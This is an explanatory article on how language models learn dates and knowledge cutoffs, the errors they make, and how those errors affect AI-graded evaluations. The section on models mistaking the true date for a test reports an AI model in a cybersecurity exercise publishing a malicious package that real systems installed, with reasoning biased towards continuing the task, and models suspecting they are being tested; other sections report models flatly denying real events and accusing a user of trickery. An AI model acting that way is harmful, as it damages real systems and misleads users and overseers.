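# How well AI models know what existed when, and how their dating errors affect AI-graded evaluation

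## What it means to say that something existed at a date

A language model is a system trained on text to predict and produce text. People ask models when a product came out, which of two inventions is older, and whether an idea was new when somebody published it. Developers also have one model grade another's answers to such questions, which means the grader needs to know the dates too. Both uses assume that the question has one right date and that the model has learned it, but often at least one of these assumptions is false.

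### Where a model gets its dates

During training, software feeds a model a very large collection of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make it better at predicting the next word. It learns dates the same way. If "iPhone" appears near "2007" in many sentences, "2007" becomes a likely continuation of a sentence about the iPhone's launch, and the model has no other record of the date. A model's stored knowledge, which papers call parametric knowledge, is what it can recall this way without search or documents.

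Even a model's sense of the present comes from regularities of this kind. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the opening words "In [year] there" for a series of consecutive years and checked which verb was likely to come next. For 1960 it is "was"; for a year far enough ahead it is "will" or "is". The first year in which the past tense was no longer the most likely differed from the end of the model's training data by about 10 months on average. For one family of models, OLMo 2, the researchers also counted how often each year appeared in a sentence with each tense in the training text. In those counts, the shift away from the past tense came at 2023, within a year of the shift in the trained models.

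Events that happen after training ends do not affect a model's parameters. The knowledge cutoff is the date, as stated by the developer, after which the model's training data contains nothing. Knowledge tends to thin out before that date, because people keep writing about an event for years, and little has yet been written about the last months before the cutoff. The effective cutoff is the date up to which a model's knowledge of a subject is good, and it is often earlier than the stated cutoff. Researchers estimate it by testing the model on dated events.

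Anthropic publishes both a reliable knowledge cutoff and an end date for training data. Its page for *Claude Fable 5.1* defines a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and gives February 2025 for an older small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives July 2025 as the end of that model's training data. Haiku 4.5 has seen some text about the five months in between, but may well get things wrong about them. Neither date is a guarantee. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers do not publish cutoffs to help testers separate old questions from new ones, and that the only strict upper bound is the model's release date. Even that bound fails if someone later adds newer facts to the model's instructions.

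### Telling a model what day it is

A model has no clock and its parameters do not change after release, so the software around it has to supply the date, usually in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the user's first message. According to its *System prompts* page, Anthropic does this at the start of every conversation in its chat apps, but not for requests sent directly through its API. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) has a slot for the current date and time, and an instruction to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. Users often cannot see that a date has been supplied. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could give the day's date although nothing they had written contained it, because the provider's servers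 had added it.

A date line gives a model the current date but no information about what happened between its training cutoff and today, and it may not change much else in the model. When van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model with a line stating the year and then varied the line, the model repeated the new year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the target in only 1.7%. A model may also treat the line as fiction. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk reproduced reasoning in which Google's Gemini leaned towards reading "2026" as a made-up setting or a request for predictions.

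### One product, several first dates

The answer to "When did X first exist?" depends on which event counts as the start. People commonly use at least six events, and each leaves a different kind of record.

| Existence date | What happened | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Somebody described the thing | A dated notebook, letter or paper |
| Patent | An inventor filed, or an office published or granted, a patent | The patent record, which carries separate dates for each step |
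| Demonstration | Somebody showed a working version to others | A recording or an eyewitness report |
| Announcement | The maker told the public | A press release |
| Sale | Buyers could get it | A sales notice, a shop listing, a receipt |
| First documented use | Somebody used the thing, or the word for it, and a record survives | The earliest dated text or object found so far |

An existence date is a date together with the event it marks. First documented use differs slightly from the other events because it shows only that the thing existed by that date, and someone may later find an older record.

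The iPhone's date shifts by 171 days depending on whether we count from its announcement or its first sale. Apple announced the phone on 9 January 2007, in a press release from the Macworld conference in San Francisco. In a second release, on 28 June 2007, it told customers that its US stores would start selling the phone at 6 p.m. the next day. In March 2007 Apple had shown the iPhone publicly but nobody could buy it, so both yes and no are defensible answers to whether it existed then, unless the question specifies which event counts.

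Everyday words such as "debut", "launched", "released" and "came out" do not settle when a product began to exist. Apple's *iPhone at ten* (2017) dates the iPhone's "debut" to 9 January 2007, while the Pew Research Center's 2008 report on the news media, quoted by Poynter (2015), dates it to June 2007. If a model is trained on both texts, its training data contains two dates for the debut, and a question-writer who asks for the debut will mark one of them wrong.

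Asking only for the year avoids the problem here, since both dates fall in 2007, but it would not help with a product that its maker announced in November and shipped in February. Laws can also have two dates. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) builds a test around a reform that cut Vietnam's 63 provinces to 34. The country adopted the reform on 12 June 2025 and put it into operation on 1 July. The safest wording names the event and, if the date varies by place, the place too, as in "On what date did Apple begin selling the iPhone in the United States?"

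Grading rules can include the same distinction. The instructions for a critic model in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) allow an answer to call a future event planned, scheduled or announced if people could have known that by the cutoff, but not to present it as having already happened. With a cutoff of March 2007, an answer may say that Apple has announced a phone, but not that Apple sells one.

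### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is to give a real thing the wrong date. An example is "The iPhone went on sale on 9 January 2007." This error is hard to catch because thousands of texts about the iPhone mention that date, which is when Apple announced the phone.

An anachronism places a thing, word or idea at a time when it did not exist. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) includes a test item in which a model must explain what "TikTok" means as if its knowledge ended in 2016. The expected answer is the sound of a clock. A model that describes the video app has given the word a meaning it acquired only later.

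A false denial is a claim that something real does not exist or did not happen, usually because it came after the model's cutoff. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked a version of ChatGPT with a September 2024 cutoff about it and got the reply "That didn't happen". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center concludes that the software is inconsistent about when it searches. That seems to explain why the two answers differed, while the old training data explains why ChatGPT was wrong when it didn't search.

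An answer such as "I can't tell; this may have happened after my training data ends" is not a false denial. Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 4.8 to answer in roughly this way, neither confirming nor denying claims about later events that it cannot check without search. Sometimes a developer writes the missing fact into the instructions. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Claude 4.6's system prompt stated that Donald Trump was the US president, because the model would otherwise deny it, and that Anthropic dropped the line for version 4.7, whose cutoff was later. A model can also deny the current year. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that during early testing, Google's Gemini 3 refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery until it got access to live information.

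The remaining error is to credit a famous latecomer with priority, which means having been first to invent, discover, publish or release something. For example, a model might name the iPhone as the first phone with a touchscreen, although IBM's Simon, which had one, went on sale in 1994. A model can make this mistake even if it dates the iPhone correctly, because the right answer depends on the existence of the Simon.

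### Why famous things come to mind first

Popularity bias is a model's tendency to recall or favour what its training data mentions often. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, and found that models were more likely to answer correctly when that count was higher. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reported a strong correlation between a subject's popularity and how well models remember facts about it.

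The strongest recent models have stored most rare facts but often fail to recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving a model the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared and having it continue or answer. They tested recall by asking plain questions without the passage. They counted facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages as rare and those from the most-viewed fifth as popular. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning first, it could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting it reason before answering narrowed that 21-point gap to 12.5 points. Page views are only a proxy for how often the training text mentions something, and Wikipedia leaves out much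 obscure material, so the storage figures probably overstate how much the models have stored about old gadgets and forgotten papers.

In the same experiment, models did worse when a question gave the later part of a statement and asked for its subject. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. The gap disappeared in multiple choice. This is relevant to questions about which thing came first. "Which phone first had a touchscreen?" is likely to be a reverse question, because a text about the Simon will usually mention the phone before its screen. So a model could recognise the Simon in a list but fail to name it unprompted.

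The explanation of how a famous thing crowds out an obscure one is partly inference, since Calderon and colleagues tested facts one at a time. Phan and Nguyen describe a case where two stored answers compete. Of the 67 models they probed, at least 20 knew of the Vietnamese reform. When asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question recovered up to 100% of the new answers. The models may have preferred the old provinces because years of text described them, compared with months for the new ones, but the comparison does not separate the volume of text from its age.

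Publicity adds to the imbalance. When Apple (2007) announced its US carrier, it described the iPhone's Visual Voicemail as "a first on any mobile phone in the world". News stories and retrospectives repeat such claims, true or not, while a similar claim by an obscure maker might survive in only one trade magazine. Each repetition strengthens the link between the famous name and the word "first".

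### What a judge does

A judge is a language model used to grade or compare answers, and the tested model is the one whose answers it grades. Developers use judges because free-text answers are hard to score by exact matching and people are too slow to read millions of them. For example, "29 June 2007", "the end of June 2007" and "that summer" may all deserve some credit.

When a judge grades with a reference answer, it receives the question, the tested model's answer and the reference, which it must treat as correct. It then mostly compares the two answers. Calderon and colleagues had their judge label each answer "correct", "incorrect", "partially correct" or "other". "Partially correct" was for answers at a different level of detail from the reference, such as a year where the reference gives a day. They excluded answers labelled "partially correct" or "other" from the score.

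A judge model can grade answers about facts it does not know if it is given a reference answer. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 to grade answers to 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, scoring each from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the reference. They also tested DeepSeek-V3 on the same questions. Its performance dropped sharply at July 2024, and it declined to answer 93% of the questions about later events. One question asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 can grade an answer without knowing about the shooting because the reference identifies the victim as "Brian Thompson, chief executive of UnitedHealthcare". Its scores agreed well with those of two human raters on 500 questions (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

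When an AI judge grades answers against a reference, any error or ambiguity in the reference affects the grades. If the question is "When did the iPhone debut?" and the reference is 9 January 2007, the day it was announced, a judge that follows its instructions will fail an answer of 29 June, the day it went on sale.

Without a reference answer, the judge has to grade against its stored knowledge, or against search results if it has them, so its own dating errors lead to wrong grades. A judge with a September 2024 cutoff and no search could mark a correct account of Maduro's capture as fabricated. A judge that treats the iPhone as the first touchscreen phone would give full marks to a model that makes the same mistake and mark down one that correctly names the IBM Simon.

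## Finding where a model's knowledge ends

Anyone who wants a model to judge answers about dated facts has to know when the model's knowledge ends. The five usual ways to find out are to read the developer's statement, ask the model, quiz it on dated events, measure how well it predicts dated text, or check which verb tense it uses for a given year. These methods can give dates years apart for the same model, partly because they don't all measure the same thing.

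### The developer's date and the model's own answer

Developers do not always state a cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues compared the results of their news quiz, LLMLagBench, with what developers had published about 35 models. They found no stated date for 12 of the models and two different dates (March and August 2024) for AI21's Jamba Large 1.7. Third-party lists also disagree. Pęzik and colleagues give July 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, while *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models come up with research ideas, gives June 2024. The *Re-Search* list also mixes knowledge cutoffs with training-data cutoffs, which can be months apart for Anthropic's models.

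Asking a model when its knowledge ends is easy but unreliable. The table compares the developers' dates with the models' own answers and the dates at which their news quiz scores dropped. Pęzik and colleagues reported all three in 2025.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in the news quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
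| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None | October 2023 | July 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

Five of the seven models named a date at least six months before their last drop. Work by van Adrichem and colleagues suggests that the date a model names comes from fine-tuning, when developers train it on a small set of example conversations after training it on a much larger body of general text (pre-training). Before fine-tuning, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answer for the current year varied with the wording of the request, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning, it always answered 2023, the most frequent year in the fine-tuning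 text. When the researchers shifted every year in that text by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by the same amount, to within a year.

So a model's answer about the present year reflects a small set of examples and is poor evidence about most of its training. The experiment concerned the current year, but a model's answer about its own cutoff probably has a similar origin. GPT-OSS-120B's answer of September 2021 is the cutoff OpenAI stated for GPT-3.5, so the model may have picked up the date from text about its predecessor.

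A tester can also ask about one fact at a time. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. They asked a model about each fact in a plain multiple-choice question, then asked again with every option listed twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the facts counted towards its score, compared with about 27% by chance, but chose an "I know" option for only 38% of the full set. It got 61% of the facts right when it chose an "I do not know" option.

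Llama 3.3 70B erred the other way, claiming knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. Whether a model says it knows a fact therefore does not show whether it does.

### Quizzing a model on dated events

A quiz tests a model's knowledge directly, but it is hard to write questions whose answers nobody could have known before a certain date. For LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by day and topic, and had a model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They then read the drafts and kept about a fifth, roughly seven for each week. They rejected "On what date in 2021 did Cinco de Mayo occur?" because the festival falls on the same date every year. They also rejected a question about the winner of the 2021 Grand National because it came from an article published in April 2022, when the answer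 was already a year old. A model whose training ended in January 2022 could have answered it and been wrongly credited with knowledge of April.

After the judge scores a model's answers from 0 to 2, the researchers order the scores by event date and run PELT, an algorithm that detects abrupt shifts in the average without requiring the number of shifts to be set in advance. They also record how often the model declines to answer, because fine-tuning may have taught it to decline questions about events after a declared date even if its training data runs later. A drop in scores would then show only where the model stops answering.

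Grok-4 comes close to the textbook pattern. It averaged about 1.7 points from the start of 2021 until late 2024, when its score fell in two steps a few weeks apart and the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 instead averaged 1.25 points up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Gemma 3 27B's score fell in similar steps. Pęzik and colleagues call these steps partial cutoffs and suggest they may correspond to separate stages of training, for example a main run that ended in early 2023 and a lighter update later.

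Their own results give some reason to doubt that explanation. Eleven models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Moonshot, have their first drop in the weeks of 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same two weeks. Harder questions from around that date could produce this pattern, as could a change in the web text that all the companies collect. Grok-4 shows no drop there, so harder questions cannot fully explain it. Whatever the cause, Claude Sonnet 4 knew the news of 2023 and 2024 less well than that of 2021 and 2022, which someone who read only its stated cutoff of January 2025 would not expect.

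Two kinds of error add noise. Some questions are easy to guess, such as which of two named players won a tennis match, and the judge can make mistakes. Pęzik and colleagues warn that if a model is asked when the boxer George Foreman died (21 March 2025) and replies that he "is still alive as of 2025", their judge could give this plausible answer a high score. All the questions come from 11 British and American news outlets, with more than a third from the Independent, so the dates hold for English-language news but may not hold for patents or software.

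### Why two quizzes can disagree

Qian and colleagues used their financial facts for the same purpose, with a simpler rule. They take a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 as its normal level and find the midpoint between that and chance. The cutoff is the last quarter in which the model's two-quarter average accuracy stays above the midpoint. If a model normally scores 79% and chance is 27%, the midpoint is 53%.

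They first had to account for questions that a model could get right without knowing the facts. They left out the 47% of numerical questions in which the option nearest to the previous month's figure was also the right answer. The Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of months, so for questions about its decisions they averaged a model's separate accuracies on rises, cuts and unchanged rates. A model that always answers "unchanged" scores one third under this method.

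By this rule, GPT-5's knowledge ends in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff of September 2024. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rule gives the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before Meta's stated cutoff of December 2023. But on the news quiz, this model's drops come in February and September 2023. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026), an audit of 15 models that also uses economic questions, found that recall in the closely related Llama 3.1 70B collapsed exactly at Meta's stated date.

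Much of the disagreement probably comes from how exact the knowledge has to be. Qian and colleagues offer four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart, so a rough memory of the year's inflation doesn't help. A model could well know who won an election in 2023 but not know that month's exchange rate. An effective cutoff applies only to one subject and level of detail, so a tester who needs one for phone releases has to write a quiz about phone releases, and ask for the day if the day matters. The threshold also has some effect. When Qian and colleagues lowered it from halfway to a third of the way up from chance, the dates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted by at most one quarter, but the gap between what GPT-4o knew and what it claimed to know grew from one quarter to six.

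A measured cutoff can also be later than the published one. DeepSeek's public summary of V4-Flash's training data gives about May 2025 as the latest collection date for some of the material, but *Re-Search* reports that Jia's audit puts the effective cutoff at July 2025.

### Reading the date from a model's predictions

A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and those probabilities partly reflect when its training text was written. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and used these probabilities to estimate it. The researchers gave models versions of Wikipedia pages from different months and measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words that actually follow. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity.

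The effective cutoff often fell well before the stated date, and the researchers traced this to two causes in the training data. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and even its recent releases contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles. Developers also run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ by a few words, leaving many old versions of an article alongside the new one. Pythia, a family of open models, showed the effect clearly. The standard version was trained on data that deliberately included extra copies of a recent Wikipedia snapshot, and its perplexity had a sharp minimum. In a version trained without those copies, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

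The newer verb-tense test by van Adrichem and colleagues needs no dated documents. They have a model continue "In [year] there" for each year from 1950 to 2050, then add up the probabilities of "was" and "were", and separately those of "is", "are" and "will". The estimated cutoff is the first year for which the present and future tenses together are more probable than the past tense. Across 13 base models (models before fine-tuning), this estimate was off by an average of 0.85 years, or 10 months, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose data ends in December 2023, the tense test gives 2022 and perplexity gives May 2019. Adding a month to the opening words reduces the average error to 0.75 years, but it puts the cutoff of one model, OLMo 2 7B, in January 2029.

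That comparison is a little unfair to the older method, because Cheng and colleagues set out to find which version of Wikipedia a model had absorbed best, and a model that best absorbed the 2019 version can also have learned news from 2023. The tense test estimates when the training text ends, but not how much a model knows about any subject near that date. Both methods need a model's word probabilities, so they suit open models better than commercial ones accessed through an API.

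It is hard to skew the tense test by putting a date in the prompt. The tenses of the small model that repeated a new year correctly but hardly ever changed its tenses to match always implied a year between 2019 and 2030, although the target years ran from 1900 to 2250. Larger models vary more. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time, and its tenses matched that year for 53.3% of the targets, the highest share among the models tested.

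### Why the last months are thin

If a model's cutoff is December 2023, people have had about a month to write about an event from that November, while an event from November 2021 has had two years of follow-up stories, court cases and encyclopedia edits. The old pages that Cheng and colleagues found add to the imbalance. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year follows the word "In" in OLMo 2's pre-training text. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second, although the data runs to the end of 2023.

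A judge is therefore unreliable on the months just before its stated cutoff, and it needs reference answers if questions about them have to stay in the evaluation. Someone who wants events that a tested model cannot have seen has to leave a margin after the cutoff, because a model may still know the biggest stories from the months after its average score drops, even though it gets most questions about that period wrong.

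### What assistants say about later events

A model asked about something after its cutoff can guess, decline to answer, or deny that it happened. LLMLagBench shows that models differ widely in how often they decline rather than guess, even though all are instructed not to speculate and to write "I don't know" when they do not know. On questions after their last drop, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 95%, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B only 13%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the figures would probably be lower without the instruction.

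Models' guesses about events after their training cutoff are rarely right. Pęzik and colleagues tested a further-trained version of Mistral Small 3.2 on 252 questions about such events. It got full marks on 7.9% and zero on 81.4%. The original Mistral model declined nearly all questions about 2025 and answered only 15, all incorrectly. Guesses can do more damage outside a test. In a forum post titled *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that Google's coding assistant offered to add references to a website about recent events, and that every link it supplied led to a missing page.

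The newer test by Qian and colleagues produced similar results for prices and statistics. GPT-5 answered that it did not know practically all of the 231 facts from after its measured knowledge ended. Llama 3.3 70B answered that it knew 22% of the facts from after its own boundary, although its accuracy on facts from that period was no better than chance.

Neither test counts false denials separately. The evidence for them comes mostly from single conversations, which illustrate how far a model can take a denial but not how common denials are. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) describes one such conversation. On 6 January 2026, the philosopher Brian Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the Nobel Peace Prize. ChatGPT replied that she had not, and that he was probably confusing the Nobel with the European Parliament's Sakharov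 Prize, which she had shared in 2024. When Earp pasted in a New York Times sentence that mentioned her Nobel, ChatGPT called it "factually wrong", suggested that the newspaper had mixed up the two prizes, and recommended a correction.

The Nobel committee announced Machado's prize in October 2025. *Re-Search* lists a cutoff of August 2025 for GPT-5.4, a later model, so the announcement very likely came after GPT-5.2's training data ended. That data did include a similar fact, that Machado had won the Sakharov Prize, which probably made GPT-5.2's denial more fluent and convincing by providing material for a correction. An AI judge could support a false denial with an equally well-argued reason.

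Andrej Karpathy argued with Gemini 3 about what year it was. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), he had access a day before the public release on 18 November 2025. Digital Watch attributes the dispute to the model's pre-training data, which ran only through 2024, and its initial lack of an internet connection. The model apologised once it could search.

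Search does not always settle a model's doubts about whether recent events are real. In the reasoning that jefftk published in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro found news pages about the current US government and described them as "alternate reality or satire". It also took the names of newer AI models in the search results for fictional projections. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case, in which the model was helping to edit a nonfiction newsletter and its reasoning treated the text as "purely fictional" because it was set in 2025. jefftk reports that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer after a long detour, so a tester who reads only the answers would miss the problem.

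### When a model takes the true date for part of a test

In some of its reasoning, Gemini also inferred that a 2026 date meant somebody was testing it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the same inference by Claude Mythos 5, in an exercise where the model was supposed to attack a simulated company but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet. The model took the 2026 date on the machines as proof that the environment was simulated, and went on to publish a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In a follow-up that September, Anthropic quoted an internal research model that, in another of these exercises, doubted that it was really June 2026 and considered whether it was inside a "future-dated" replica of the world.

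It is less clear whether the date caused these mistakes. Anthropic's follow-up describes the model's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. The company showed the outputs from the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. It may have used the unexpected year to justify a conclusion it was already leaning towards.

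Other reports of models noticing tests do not involve the true date. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) quotes several passages in which the model recognised an artificial setting. In the one passage that depends on a date, an email in a simulated mailbox was stamped two hours later than the model expected, on a fictional day in November 2024.

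## Measuring how well a model dates inventions, releases and events

A model may know a product well and still give the wrong year for it. A tester can measure how often this happens by asking the model to date many inventions, releases and events, then comparing its answers with records. The score depends heavily on which questions the tester picks and how they count errors, so it is best to decide both before running the test.

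### Writing the questions

Every question should name the event that counts, so that only one existence date is correct. The date should come from a record made at the time by someone in a position to know it. Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata are quicker to use, and many published tests rely on them, but they contain errors.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives an idea of how often reference dates are wrong. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions to estimate a model's size from the number of obscure facts it can recall. Of these, 557 came from Wikidata, and many asked for the founding year of a university, museum or town. In spot checks, about 95% of Wikidata's founding years agreed with other web sources. Wikidata gave 2015 for Makran Medical College, for example, where Wikipedia gives 2017. At that rate of agreement, a model that knew every date would score only about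 95%. After Li corrected such mistakes, some questions that had seemed too hard for all six of the models used to rank difficulty turned out to be easier, because correct answers had been marked wrong.

Questions can also be ambiguous when places share a name. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida, and about 12% of Li's more obscure Wikidata questions had a similar flaw. Li fixed them by adding a detail such as the country or region. The added detail can also help a model remember the answer, and about 30% of the candidates for the hardest group became too easy to stay in it.

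A question that asks for a date must not reveal it. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) dropped every event whose description contained a year. Multiple-choice options can also help reveal the answer. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini got 66.67% of multiple-choice questions about 2024 news right, even though the paper attributes the lower scores on recent news to its absence from the training data. A model that scores this well on events it has never read about is partly relying on the options, so it is safer to have the model write the date itself.

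Finally, the tester should sort the questions by fame and by distance from the model's cutoff, because an overall average can hide large differences. Page views are a convenient measure of fame. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) uses the median number of human visits to a Wikipedia article during 2020, and reports that models were more likely to know a dated fact when the articles about its subject and object had more visits. The tester should measure distance from the effective cutoff, not the stated one, because accuracy can start to fall well before the stated date. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (Wallat, Jatowt and Anand, 2024) found that in tests of older models, the decline began several years before the training data ended. Reasonable groups might be the last year before the cutoff, the four years before that, and everything earlier. Each group needs both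 famous and obscure items, or the tester can't separate the effect of fame from the effect of distance.

### Scoring the answers

For each question, the error is the year the model gives minus the reference year, so a positive error means that the model's date is too late. Four measures summarise the errors:

- Exact-year accuracy is the share of questions with an error of zero.
- The share within a tolerance is the share with an error no larger than a chosen number of years in either direction.
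- Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs.
- Mean signed error is the average with the signs kept, and shows whether a model tends to date things too late or too early.

Here is an invented example with five products.

| Product | Reference year | Model's answer | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1994 | 1994 | 0 |
| Games console | 2001 | 2001 | 0 |
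| Music player | 2007 | 2008 | +1 |
| E-reader | 2012 | 2009 | −3 |
| Pocket computer | 1985 | 1991 | +6 |

Two of the five answers are exact, so exact-year accuracy is 40%. Three are within one year, so accuracy within one year is 60%. The mean absolute error is (0 + 0 + 1 + 3 + 6) / 5 = 2.0 years, and the mean signed error is (0 + 0 + 1 − 3 + 6) / 5 = +0.8 years. The model dates these products slightly too late on average, but only because of the pocket computer, without which the mean signed error would be −0.5 years.

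One very wrong answer can dominate both averages. Wallat and colleagues found an answer that was off by more than 300 years. If the invented model gave a sixth answer that was 300 years too late, its mean absolute error would rise from 2.0 to 51.7 years, while its median absolute error would rise only from 1 to 2 years. A tester should also report the median and look at the worst answers one by one.

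Every error figure should also come with the share of questions the model declined, because declining can lower the average error. Suppose the invented model had declined the e-reader and the pocket computer. Its mean absolute error over the remaining three answers would be 0.33 years, but it would still have dated only two of five products exactly. As in the news quiz, some models decline far more often than others. Li found that when GPT-4.1 failed to answer an obscure question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 98% of the time rather than declining, compared with an average of 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's full set, below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 72.6%, and Li attributes most of the gap to Sonnet 4 declining more often.

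The right tolerance depends on the purpose. A tolerance of one year may be fine for a Victorian bridge, but it is useless for deciding which of two phones released four months apart came out first. A wide tolerance also rewards guessing. If all the products in a test came out within the same 20 years, a random guess at the year is right about 5% of the time, and a guess near the middle of the range is within one year about 15% of the time. Where the record gives a day, it is better to compute the error in days, because a grader that compares only the years would count 31 December 2007 and 1 January 2008 as a full year apart.

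Small tests give imprecise scores. With 100 questions and an exact-year accuracy of 40%, the standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 100, or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 50%. With 1,000 questions, the interval narrows to between 37% and 43%. A tester who wants to compare obscure recent products with famous old ones needs a few hundred questions about each, because the precision of each group's score depends on the number of questions in that group.

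### Dates of historical events

Wallat and colleagues collected events from Wikipedia's pages for individual years between 1750 and 2023 and asked six models when each one happened. They used 3,000 events for each level of precision. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Year | Month | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.0 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Command R+ | 75.5 | 47.2 | 38.7 |
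| Jamba 1.5 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 36.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.5 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 62.9 | 22.2 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 | 17.9 | 13.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy was 27% lower in relative terms when it had to give the exact day rather than just the year, and Llama 3.1's was 75% lower. A model that grades answers about years well enough may therefore grade answers about exact dates poorly.

Jamba 1.5 and Qwen 2.5 did better on days than on months, even though anyone who knows the day of an event also knows its month. The cause is probably technical. The researchers asked for dates in a fixed day-month-year format, but many models ignored it, and the usual automatic scoring methods failed to match "11-11-1995" with "11th of November 1995". The researchers had to write their own date-matching program, but differences in format or in the sample of events may still have shifted some scores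 by several points.

A plot of Llama 3.1's errors in years shows that most answers were close to the right year. The model tended to date events too late, though, which would give it a positive mean signed error.

Another of their tests shows that a model can know a fact without knowing its date. The researchers took 10,000 facts from Wikidata and asked about each in two ways, for example "Who was the American president in 2005?" and "When was Bush the American president?" GPT-4 answered correctly for 31.4% of the facts in the first form, but for only 16.5% in both forms. The other five models failed the second form for between 55% and 68% of the facts they got right in the first.

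All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's best models would very likely score higher. But Wikipedia's year pages list mostly major events, so the six models would probably have done worse on minor ones.

### Asking what was true on a given date

A tester can also supply the date and ask for the fact. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 15 models, covering heads of state, company bosses, athletes' teams and posts in other organisations. Each question came in two forms. One named a single day, as in "Who served as the CEO of Apple on 1 January 1998?", and the other gave the whole period, in this case from 1 September 1997 to 23 August 2011.

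Thirteen of the 15 models did better with the whole period. GPT-4o, the best of them, improved from 72.0% to 75.8%. The researchers think the longer form gives a model more context. It also contains the two dates that texts about Steve Jobs are most likely to mention. With the first form, a model has to work out that an ordinary day in 1998 falls between them.

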